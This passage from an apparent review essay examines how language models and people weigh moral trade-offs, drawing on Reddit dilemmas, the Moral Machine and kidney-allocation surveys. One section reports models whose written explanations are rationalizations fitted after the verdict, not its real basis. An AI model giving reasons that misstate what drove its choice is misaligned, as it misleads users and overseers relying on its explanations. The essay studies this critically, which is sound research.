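The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The average gap was 25 percentage points for the OpenAI models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a "council" that pooled answers from different models. The gap was small where at least 90 percent of commenters agreed, but where they split almost evenly it rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and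 30 for the council.

Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points off when 95 percent of people agree and 45 points off when 55 percent do. A gap of 34 points on an even split means that the model gives one of the two verdicts about 84 percent of the time, as a person with a fairly settled view might. The study compares one model asked 32 times with 32 people who may each weigh the values differently. This shows that a single model can't stand in for a crowd, but the model could still weigh the values as many people in it do.

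It would be more worrying if the models' settled views all leaned the same way. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that on dilemmas that divided people, even the best models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable". The published version omits which verdict it was. The two versions also differ on whether 63 percent of the comments were for or against the narrator, so it is hard to tell whether the models were more lenient than people.

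### The values people and models name

To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope, a system that picks out the values mentioned in a text. It found 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". The researchers grouped these with clustering software, had GPT-4o-mini label and tidy the groups, and asked five annotators to revise the result. Four of the five settled on the same 60 values.

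People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of mentions by models and 5.5 percent by people. Some of this difference probably has the same cause as the gap in verdicts, since a crowd of strangers will raise more concerns than a few models with similar training.

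These counts show little about trade-offs. In the paper's opening example, the narrator's brother wants help paying for graduate school, and the narrator can afford it but has two children. One reply defends refusing because the narrator has a greater obligation to the children, while another condemns refusing because family comes first. Both replies appeal to family but reach opposite verdicts, so a count of values would miss their disagreement about which family duty matters more.

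Russo and colleagues also tried to steer the models with profiles of value weights. They measured how often people mentioned each of the 60 values, let these frequencies vary by topic, and drew a random profile for each model answer. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1, and they told the model to let the weights guide its judgment. The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8 on the original dilemmas and from 24 to 11 on 300 new ones. The second result is fairer because the researchers compared several settings of the method on the original dilemmas, where the other settings left gaps of 12 to 18 points.

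They report an even larger improvement on the most divided dilemmas, from 31 points to 5. This is surprisingly good, because even a model with exactly the right probabilities would average about 7 points off an even split by chance if it gave 32 independent answers.

The weights in these profiles measure how often people mention a value, which may differ from how much they would give up for it. People may often mention politeness but abandon it as soon as it is inconvenient. Varied prompts also produce varied answers, which narrows the gap on divided dilemmas even if the weights are wrong. Variety can't fully explain the improvement, though, because profiles based on six broad moral foundations brought none. Testing the same 60 values with shuffled weights would show how much the weights themselves contribute.

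### Finding the facts that matter

The judge in the honesty example knew h and k from the start, but in real life people have to notice what is at stake before they can weigh it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested five abilities separately: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them by importance, giving reasons why they matter, combining those reasons into a conclusion, and recognizing what further information would help.

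Six models and 22 members of the public first answered 12 vignettes from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each ability, and the researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. They then repeated the experiment with 12 new scenarios, after removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. The table shows which models scored significantly better or worse than the humans.

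| Ability | Ready-made vignettes | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighting them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | No difference |
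| Spotting missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The reversal is clearest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judging by its scores, assessors would prefer its weighting to the human answer about 54 percent of the time on the ready-made vignettes, but 42 percent of the time on the new scenarios. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 never scored significantly below people. The researchers picked the best human answer to each vignette, so the models were held to a higher standard than a typical human answer.

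The weighting scores depend partly on the first ability, because a participant who misses a fact cannot weigh it. The two models that did worse at weighting also had the lowest scores for finding the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving every participant the same inputs at each stage.

Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and assessors rated their answers no higher than other people's. Perhaps expertise in moral philosophy doesn't help much with everyday cases, or perhaps lay assessors don't recognize it. If they don't, their ratings of weighting may be unreliable too.

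### The same conflict told another way

A model with a stable trade-off rule should base its verdict on what happened, not on how someone describes it. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 forum posts from early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The researchers also changed the question format on a smaller sample. The last column of the table is a judgment about what a consistent judge would do.

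| Change | Verdicts that flipped | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% | Yes |
| New point of view, such as a retelling in the third person | 24.3% | Usually |
| Persuasive line, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% | Only if the line adds no evidence |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% | Yes |
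| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | Yes, unless writing it brings up something new |
| No instructions or answer options | 55.0% | Not necessarily, since the model may give advice instead |

The models changed their verdicts 4 to 13 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a question unchanged, so the surface edits had no clear effect. Changing the point of view did have one. For 37.9 percent of all the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Each dilemma apparently had eight chances to flip (four models times two rewrites), so the 24.3 percent rate better indicates how often a single user would get a different verdict.

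These flips are partly excusable, because a first-person account comes from an interested party, and a careful reader might trust it less than the same events told by a neutral narrator. The researchers also concede that their rewrites can subtly change how intentional an act seems or how close the people are. But one rewrite kept the first person and mainly replaced the forum's wording, ending the post with "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts, and it is hard to see why that change in wording should affect who was to blame.

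The persuasive lines differ in how much evidence they provide. An admission such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator and may reasonably change a verdict. A narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong is hardly evidence at all, yet it raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 points. If the models were simply flattering the user, one would expect that share to fall.

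The researchers conclude that the format of the question matters more than anything in the story. The three structured formats all asked for a verdict and an explanation, yet their verdicts agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. This comparison probably overstates the effect of format, because its sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable.

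Even so, the format could greatly change any estimate of a model's weights. The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2 percent in the standard format to 9.2 percent when the model received only the story. A researcher who fitted weights to each set of answers separately would find quite different levels of tolerance for the same conduct. Some of the apparent change comes from converting free advice into verdicts, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 66.1 percent of the time.

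Verdicts flipped most often on dilemmas where a model had already given varying answers to the same question. The considerations on each side of these dilemmas are presumably close to balanced, so the verdicts that reveal most about a trade-off are also the most sensitive to wording.

### Competence and reasonableness

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). Co-author Joshua May, whose university runs UAB Reporter, doesn't think current systems are competent in this sense, but thinks future ones might be.

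The paper proposes tests that models can't pass by recalling familiar questions and the commentary on them. Researchers would write unfamiliar cases, ask about them in several formats, and change both details that should matter and details that shouldn't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week shouldn't affect the judgment. Kilov and colleagues' new scenarios and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites each carry out part of this proposal. But as with Delphi's test cases, a model could pass by responding to the right details, regardless of how much weight it gave each one.

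Haas and colleagues also point out that an appropriate output is hard to define because moral norms vary between cultures. Snoswell and colleagues go further in *Beyond Verdicts*, arguing that evaluators should mostly stop looking for correct answers. They write that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, and that different ways of combining their judgments give different results. The combined judgments may even be intransitive, which means that they run in a circle: one act counts as worse than a second and the second as worse than a third, yet the third counts as worse than the first. Yet only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed assess whether verdicts are reasonable.

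They propose judging a model as we judge one another in a society where people disagree. A reasonable agent's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and it can justify them with adequate reasons. It also treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even if they would have decided differently.

By this standard, the gap that Russo and colleagues found on divided dilemmas may be harmless. If people split evenly, both verdicts are probably within the acceptable range, and it is not unreasonable for a model to give one of them 84 percent of the time. The inconsistency that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found would count against a model much more. Somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and human judgments are the obvious evidence, so this approach still needs comparisons to people. It also allows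 a wide range of trade-offs. Two models could weigh honesty against harm very differently and both be reasonable, but a user would want to know which one they were consulting.

### Scoring the reasoning with expert rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons, without requiring a particular verdict. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a patient who opposes medication asks whether to follow a therapist's advice to start it. A response gains credit for weighing the effects of each choice and loses credit for claiming that the patient must put the therapist's interests first.

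Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, which represents how much it matters to a good response, not the weight of a value. A response earns points for weighing health against personal beliefs, whichever it favors. The creators checked this by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This makes the benchmark fair to both sides of a dilemma, but the score doesn't depend on how a model balances them.

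The criteria for logical process, which cover how a response integrates conflicting considerations, are the most relevant to trade-offs. Across 14 models, the intermediate reasoning met an average of 47.9 percent of these criteria, ranging from 26.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1 percent for Qwen3-235B. The average for avoiding harmful recommendations was 81.1 percent. This gap is less striking given that a response can satisfy a criterion against bad advice by leaving the subject out, but has to explain a trade-off to get credit for one.

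Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Open-weight models such as Qwen3 show their full reasoning, but the companies behind closed models often release only a summary, which may omit steps that would have earned points. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, did the grading and matched human graders well but not perfectly.

### Whether the reasons explain the choice

A model's written reasons may not show what produced its choice. If so, we can learn nothing about its trade-offs from better reasons. Almost half of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts were really based on those justifications.

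One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases supports the objection. A man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation was that he had been "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3's was that he should have respected her autonomy. But he had treated her the same way in both versions, so his behavior can't explain why the verdict changed. The researchers regard such explanations as rationalizations fitted to a verdict. Their standard format makes this almost unavoidable, because the model writes its explanation after the verdict, too late to influence it.

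Reasons written before the verdict, however, may influence it. Asking for reasons first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, while repeating the question changed about 8 percent, although the samples differed and the first contained more borderline cases. Stating values in the prompt can also change a model's verdict, as the value profiles of Russo and colleagues did.

Longer reasoning doesn't make verdicts stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before they answer, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent. The verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time when the models checked their conclusion in all three formats, and 76.2 percent of the time when they checked it in none. The checking may not have caused the disagreement, because difficult cases probably lead to both.

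So the objection is correct that we can't infer a model's value weights from its explanations alone. The same caution applies to the people on the forum, who may also have decided first and found their reasons later. But a person who wants advice can still judge an argument on its merits, wherever it came from. Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on and checking whether the verdict changes. One reply in the graduate school case condemns the narrator for refusing to pay if they can afford it without putting their children at risk. A model that gives this reason should change its verdict if paying would leave the children without a home.

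## The Moral Machine: a neural network against models with explicit weights

The Moral Machine is a website with dilemmas about self-driving cars. Delphi's cases and the Reddit posts describe their stakes in words, but a short list of numbers completely describes each Moral Machine dilemma. Researchers can write down a trade-off rule, fit its weights to millions of verdicts and look for the dilemmas where it fails. Agrawal and colleagues did this using a neural network, and found that an explicit rule with good average accuracy got some trade-offs backwards.

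### The dilemmas

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail, and the participant chooses whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types: a dog, a cat and eighteen kinds of people, such as a girl, a male doctor and a criminal. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally, or where there is no signal.

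A session consists of thirteen dilemmas. Twelve come from six designed contrasts, two from each: humans against pets, young against old, more against fewer, women against men, fit against large, and high against low social status. The thirteenth puts random characters on both sides. The crossing signal and the car's course vary independently of the characters, so the data contain many conflicts between obeying the law and other considerations, such as saving a child.

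Other conflicts are much rarer. In the age contrast both groups are the same size, and in the numbers contrast the larger group contains everyone in the smaller one plus extra characters. Neither contrast sets three elderly people against one child. Only the random dilemmas can do that, and they probably make up about one decision in thirteen.

Awad and colleagues found that visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones, so visitors spared the young about three times out of four. This difference is an average over the other features of the dilemmas, so it doesn't show how the preference changes when, for example, the young are crossing illegally.

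### Three explicit models and a network

Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They began with three explicit models. All three give each side a value v and apply the logistic choice rule to the difference between the two values, but they calculate v differently:

- Utilitarian: v = Σ uᵢlᵢ
- Deontological: v = Σ λₘfₘ
- Hybrid: v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

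Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on a side, and uᵢ is the weight of one such character. fₘ is 1 if moral principle m applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the strength of that principle. The researchers started with two principles. A side loses value if saving it requires the car to swerve, and also if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The hybrid model therefore has 22 weights, 20 for characters and 2 for principles.

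The name "utilitarian" is loose, because a utilitarian in the usual sense would give every person the same weight. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study with a slightly different set of decisions, also tested a model that gave all characters equal weight. It predicted 57.1 percent of decisions correctly, compared with 73.2 percent for the model with free weights.

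The neural network has 42 inputs: twenty counts for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one number for the side the car is heading towards and one for the crossing signal. The hybrid model uses the same facts, but it must give a girl the same weight on either side of the road and penalize illegal crossing equally whoever is crossing. In the network, which has more than 3,000 adjustable parameters, any input can change the effect of any other. The researchers tested every model on dilemmas left out of its training.

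### Using the network to find missing principles

In their method, which they call scientific regret minimization, the researchers first train the network and fit the explicit model to the same decisions. They then list the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most and look for a feature these dilemmas share. They express this feature as a new principle, add it to the explicit model, refit all the weights and make a new list. They stop when the explicit model predicts about as well as the network.

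In the dilemmas at the top of the first list, the car could stay on course and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. For one of them, the hybrid model predicted that 69.9 percent of people would choose to kill the person. The network predicted 27.2 percent, and 30.1 percent of the 2,541 respondents did. The hybrid's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in weight between the human and the animal, so it favored the animal. The researchers added a principle that favors humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

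In another group of dilemmas on the list, the model underestimated people's preference for the young. Agrawal and colleagues recognized both patterns as contrasts that the website's designers had built in, and added principles for all six of the built-in contrasts. In the next round they added finer distinctions, such as pregnant women against other people, and separated contrasts between children and adults from those between adults and the elderly. In the last two rounds they let the strength of each principle depend on the crossing signal, the car's course, and the combination of the two.

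The explicit model is corrected against a neural network's predictions instead of the real decisions because the largest gaps between the explicit model and the data are often errors in the data. In the dilemma with the largest gap, a car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4 percent of 649 respondents chose to kill the four people, compared with between 11.3 and 25.5 percent in 44 similar dilemmas. A researcher who accepted this result would have looked for a principle that favors pets.

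If y is the recorded answer, f(x) the true tendency in dilemma x and g(x) the explicit model's prediction, then the expected squared gap between the data and the model is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term on the right is what the researchers want to find. Replacing y with the network's prediction f̂ gives

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

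The network is the better guide when the last two terms, which come from its own errors, add up to less than σ². Its errors shrink as the dataset grows, while the noise in a single answer stays the same and the largest chance deviations become more extreme as dilemmas are added. If 100,000 dilemmas were each answered by 100 people drawn from an evenly split population, the largest deviation from 50% would be about 20 percentage points by chance alone.

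Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues treated it as met once the network predicted better than the explicit model, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee it. The formula also assumes random noise, and chance can't explain 649 people producing 99.4 percent if the true figure was near 20. A recording fault or one user submitting the same answer hundreds of times seems more likely. The network is still useful in this case, because its prediction for a dilemma depends mostly on similar dilemmas and isn't much affected by one corrupted result. For the same reason, it could miss a real moral exception that applies to only a few dilemmas.

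### A small average gap and reversed trade-offs

The table shows how often each model predicted an individual decision correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Hybrid with the six designed contrasts | 0.760 |
| With additional contrasts | 0.764 |
| With pairs of conditions | 0.764 |
| With combinations of three conditions (final explicit model) | 0.768 |
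| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Upper bound | 0.804 |

The upper bound of 0.804 comes from predicting the majority answer to each dilemma in the data. It is too high because the predictions were tested on the same answers used to make them. If only one person answered a dilemma, for example, the prediction for it is always right. The hybrid closes 84 percent of the gap between a coin toss and this upper bound, and the final model closes 88 percent. Both percentages would be higher with a realistic upper bound.

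By these averages the hybrid was a good model, only 1.2 points behind the network. But in the dilemma described above it correctly predicted the answers of only about 30 percent of respondents, while predicting the majority answer would have been correct for about 70 percent. A shortfall of about 40 points on just 3 percent of all decisions would account for the entire 1.2-point gap. Someone who looked only at accuracy could easily have concluded that the hybrid's weights described how people trade lawfulness against human life.

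The study's supplementary tables show why no choice of weights could have fixed the hybrid. When the car was heading towards a man, with a dog on the other side, 66 percent of visitors saved the man if he was crossing illegally and 81 percent if he was crossing legally. When the car was heading towards a girl, with an old woman on the other side, the corresponding figures for saving the girl were 66 and 89 percent. The hybrid has a single weight for the crossing signal, so it must predict the same rise from 66 percent in both cases. On the logistic scale, the signal counted for almost twice as much between the girl and the old woman as between the man and the dog, so the weight of lawfulness relative to other values depends on who is on the road.

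This also makes the final model's weights easy to misread. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but the preference for people comes from a separate principle for dilemmas that set humans against animals, which has a weight of 1.034. Dividing the first two weights would therefore give a badly wrong exchange rate between dogs and men. The model has also grown from 22 weights to about 210, many of which overlap. For instance, a woman's value depends on her own weight and on the principle for dilemmas between men and women, and different ways of dividing it between them might predict almost equally well. Agrawal and colleagues call the model entirely interpretable. A reader can look up every weight and work out any prediction by hand, but few of the weights mean much on their own.

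In a newer study, *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine decisions. It predicted 77.1 percent of the decisions on held-out dilemmas, though from a different selection of the data. To find out how it ranked the characters, they generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how much each character's presence changed the probability of saving its side. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, while a criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a cat by 5.

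These effects are averaged over dilemmas with many other characters, so they don't show which of two characters people would save if they had to choose between just those two. An old woman ranks just below a cat by these effects, but in the earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' study, 67 percent of visitors saved an old woman over a cat, even though she was crossing illegally and saving her meant swerving.

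### Criminals, children and missing signals

A pattern found by searching through a dataset may be an accident of that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore tested three of their findings on 2,086 new participants, using preregistered predictions.

The rule that favors humans over animals had failed when all the humans were criminals. In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a man, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. Under every combination of signal and car position, they saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than each of the other men. The researchers call this criminal dehumanization. They argue that the model already gave criminals a low weight, so the further penalty must mean that people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans. They may be right, but the model could also need the extra penalty because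 the value of a criminal doesn't combine with other considerations in the additive way the model assumes.

This effect had the same direction among the new participants, but its level was different. When the car was heading towards a criminal who was crossing illegally, 37 percent of the website's visitors saved the criminal over the dog, compared with 63 percent of the new participants. Even a model that fitted the website's data perfectly would therefore have predicted the wrong majority choice for this group.

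The second experiment concerned children. Suppose visitors choose between saving a girl and saving an old woman, and then between the same two with an adult woman added to each side. In any model that adds up fixed weights, the added women cancel out and the prediction stays the same. In the website's data, visitors' choices did stay nearly the same when the girl was crossing legally. When she was crossing illegally and the car was heading towards her, 66 percent saved her if she was alone, but only 53 percent saved her side if a woman was with her. The researchers suggest that people don't blame children for breaking the law, but do blame the adult beside them. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference showed none.

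The third experiment dealt with crossings that have no signal. When the car was heading towards the person whom respondents tended to favor, such as a woman rather than a man, the share who saved that person was halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing, as one might expect. When the car was heading towards the man, 14 percent saved him, below the halfway point of 25 percent. All eight predictions in this experiment held. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who already want to save the woman assume that the man in front of the car is probably at fault.

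However, the halfway test may exaggerate this effect. Suppose that under the logistic rule a legal crossing adds 1.5 to a person's score and an illegal one subtracts 1.5. If 50 percent would save someone when there is no signal, 82 percent would save that person when crossing legally and 18 percent when crossing illegally, so the halfway point is 50. If only 14 percent would save someone without a signal, the shares are 42 and 4 percent, and the halfway point is 23. The rule contains no bias against that second person, yet it produces almost the whole difference that the researchers observed. The published tables give only the averages of the legal and illegal shares, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain after correcting for this.

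### What it took to recover the structure

The verdicts contained much of the trade-off structure, including interactions missing from the first models. This suggests that verdicts alone can sometimes reveal how people weigh values, though the conditions here were unusually favorable.

One was the size of the dataset. In the earlier version of the study, the network predicted better than the explicit models only when it had more than about 100,000 decisions. With fewer, it couldn't have been used to find their mistakes. The network's advantage also depends on the explicit model being wrong. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) tested this on simulated populations of Moral Machine participants, and found that a network outperformed an explicit statistical model when that model's assumptions didn't match how the population decided.

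The design also mattered. Because the signal and the car's course varied independently of the characters, the same pair of pedestrians appeared under every combination of conditions. Forty-two numbers specified each dilemma, so two respondents could not have imagined different numbers or types of victims. Delphi's training data had neither property. A network trained on them might show that some explicit model was wrong, but researchers would struggle to tell which stakes that model had weighed wrongly.

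The Moral Machine's design may also have created some of the structure. In twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in a session, the two groups differ along one of six dimensions, and visitors could easily have noticed that a question was "about" age or gender and answered on that basis. If so, a principle such as favoring humans over animals partly describes how people respond to a quiz with recognizable question types. The random dilemmas mix these contrasts, so they could be used to check this.

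Finally, the method needed people to interpret the errors. The researchers also tried an automatic method that started with all the hybrid's features and their two- and three-way combinations, then repeatedly removed those without a clear effect. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, below the 0.760 that the explicit model reached after one round of human interpretation. A rule such as "all the victims on one side are human and all those on the other are animals" involves at least twenty inputs, so a search through combinations of up to three could not find it. Human judgment also had an advantage, because the residuals pointed to only two of the six contrasts and the researchers knew the other four from the website's design. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a language model to find and name what an explicit model is missing, but tests this on choices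 between options with several attributes, not on moral dilemmas.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have also put the dilemmas to language models as text. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with people, and found that the models broadly shared people's preferences between groups but were more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the comparison to 52 models, most of which answered between 10,000 and 50,000 generated dilemmas.

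Both studies measure each preference as Awad and colleagues did, by subtracting the probability of sparing one kind of character from the probability of sparing the other. People's preference for humans over pets was about 0.6, so they spared the human 80 percent of the time. GPT-4's was above 0.9, so it spared the human more than 95 percent of the time. GPT-4's preference for women over men was 0.4, compared with 0.1 for people, and its preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, also compared with 0.1 for people.

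A model can exaggerate people's preferences and still make the same trade-offs, since all its weights may be larger by the same factor, as with the majority labels in the honesty example. Converted to the logistic scale, GPT-4's preferences for humans over pets and for lawful over unlawful pedestrians were both about twice as strong as people's, so the balance between them was roughly the same. But its preferences for women and for pedestrians were more than four times as strong as people's. This suggests that GPT-4 gave gender about twice as much weight relative to lawfulness as people did, although the conversion is approximate because the published figures are rounded and average over everything else in the dilemma. Some of the general exaggeration arises because the human figures combine people who disagree, as in Russo and colleagues' comparison of models with Reddit commenters.

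Some models had preferences opposite to people's. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored passengers over pedestrians, large people over fit ones and lower over higher social status. PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group. Updates could also reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers by 0.7, and a later version favored pedestrians by the same amount.

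Bin Ahmad and Takemoto treated each model's nine preferences as coordinates and calculated their distance from the human preferences. A version of GPT-4 was the closest at 0.6, and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 were the furthest at about 2.0. Among open-weight models, larger ones tended to be closer to people. New versions were not reliably closer than old ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance doubled from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

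Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 75 model configurations, almost all from 2024 and 2025. The distance between models and people fell by about 21 percent for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model would have to be a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size explained half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially if they were small. The fitted coefficients imply that the distance is about 30 percent shorter for a reasoning model than for a non-reasoning one at 1 billion parameters, and 9 percent shorter at 100 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes models' preferences on these dilemmas as exaggerated and almost deterministic. That description is based on Takemoto's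 original study of four models, so it isn't evidence about the models of late 2026.

The distance has the same weakness as the hybrid's accuracy. It compares nine averages, so a model could match all nine while treating lawfulness as equally important in every dilemma, which people don't do. To find out whether a language model shares people's trade-offs, researchers would have to compare how its preferences change between dilemmas, for example whether an illegal crossing counts for less when the other victim is a dog.

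### Preferences and ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, object to using the Moral Machine to test whether a system is ethical. The data describe what people say they want a car to do, and it doesn't follow that the car ought to do it. Philosophers design dilemmas to bring out tensions between moral theories, so a dilemma has no agreed right answer to score a system against. A benchmark of ethics also assumes that there are moral facts to measure against, which many philosophers deny. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a company whose car scored well would advertise it as more ethical than its competitors.

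The researchers who collected and used the data can reply, as Delphi's creators did, that they only describe what people think. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, and they state in their supplement that they do not endorse valuing any humans above others. Takemoto likewise says that the distance refers to the average preferences of mostly Western participants, not to a universal moral standard. This reply is sufficient for Agrawal and colleagues' purposes, because how much people penalize illegal crossing is a fact about people, and a model can be right or wrong about it regardless of which morality is correct.

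The reply is less convincing when researchers treat closeness to people's judgments as an improvement. bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that larger models "generally make better ethical decisions", which their measurements can't show. LaCroix and Luccioni also point out that several of the Moral Machine's creators later proposed a system that would use these data to make ethical decisions by voting.

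Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Suppose a model followed this rule by ignoring age, gender, fitness and social status, but otherwise matched people's preferences exactly. Using bin Ahmad and Takemoto's figures for people, its distance from them would be about 0.62. The distance is roughly the same for the best version of GPT-4, which exaggerated most of people's preferences, including the one for women over men.

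## Kidney allocation: matching simple preferences and missing the trade-offs

There are far fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one, so somebody has to decide who receives each. To study this decision, researchers describe two patients by a few attributes and ask survey participants which should get the only available kidney. As in the Moral Machine, a short list of facts completely specifies each case. Researchers have also trained language models on people's kidney choices to test whether a model can learn trade-offs from them. They have asked the same people the same questions on different days to test whether people have stable trade-offs for a model to learn.

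### One attribute or several

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, John Dickerson and colleagues gave language models from 2024 and 2025 fourteen questions from a survey in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2021). Each patient has an age, a number of dependent children and a number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. In nine questions, the patients differ in only one attribute. For example, one is 18 and the other is 55. The answers to these questions show which value of that attribute someone prefers, but not how much weight they give it relative to the other attributes.

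In the other five questions, the patients differ in two or three attributes. One of these still has no conflict, because the younger patient also has more dependents. Only the remaining four make the respondent give up one consideration for another.

Each model answered each of the fourteen questions 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but agreed with it less on dependents. Most people favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

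GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers to all nine single-attribute questions, choosing the younger patient, the lighter drinker or the patient with more dependents at least 95 percent of the time. The table shows how often each model chose patient A in the four questions in which the attributes conflict. Patients have no dependents and don't drink unless the table says otherwise.

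| Patient A | Patient B | Choosing A means that | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 90 | Age 32, 2 drinks | 2 drinks outweigh 58 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Age 32, 2 dependents | Age 18 | 2 dependents outweigh 14 years | 0% | 35% | 97% | 3% |
| Age 32, 1 dependent, 1 drink | Age 32, 2 dependents, 2 drinks | 1 drink outweighs 1 dependent | 0% | 20% | 18% | 100% |
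| Age 55, 2 dependents, 2 drinks | Age 18 | 2 dependents outweigh 37 years and 2 drinks | 2% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

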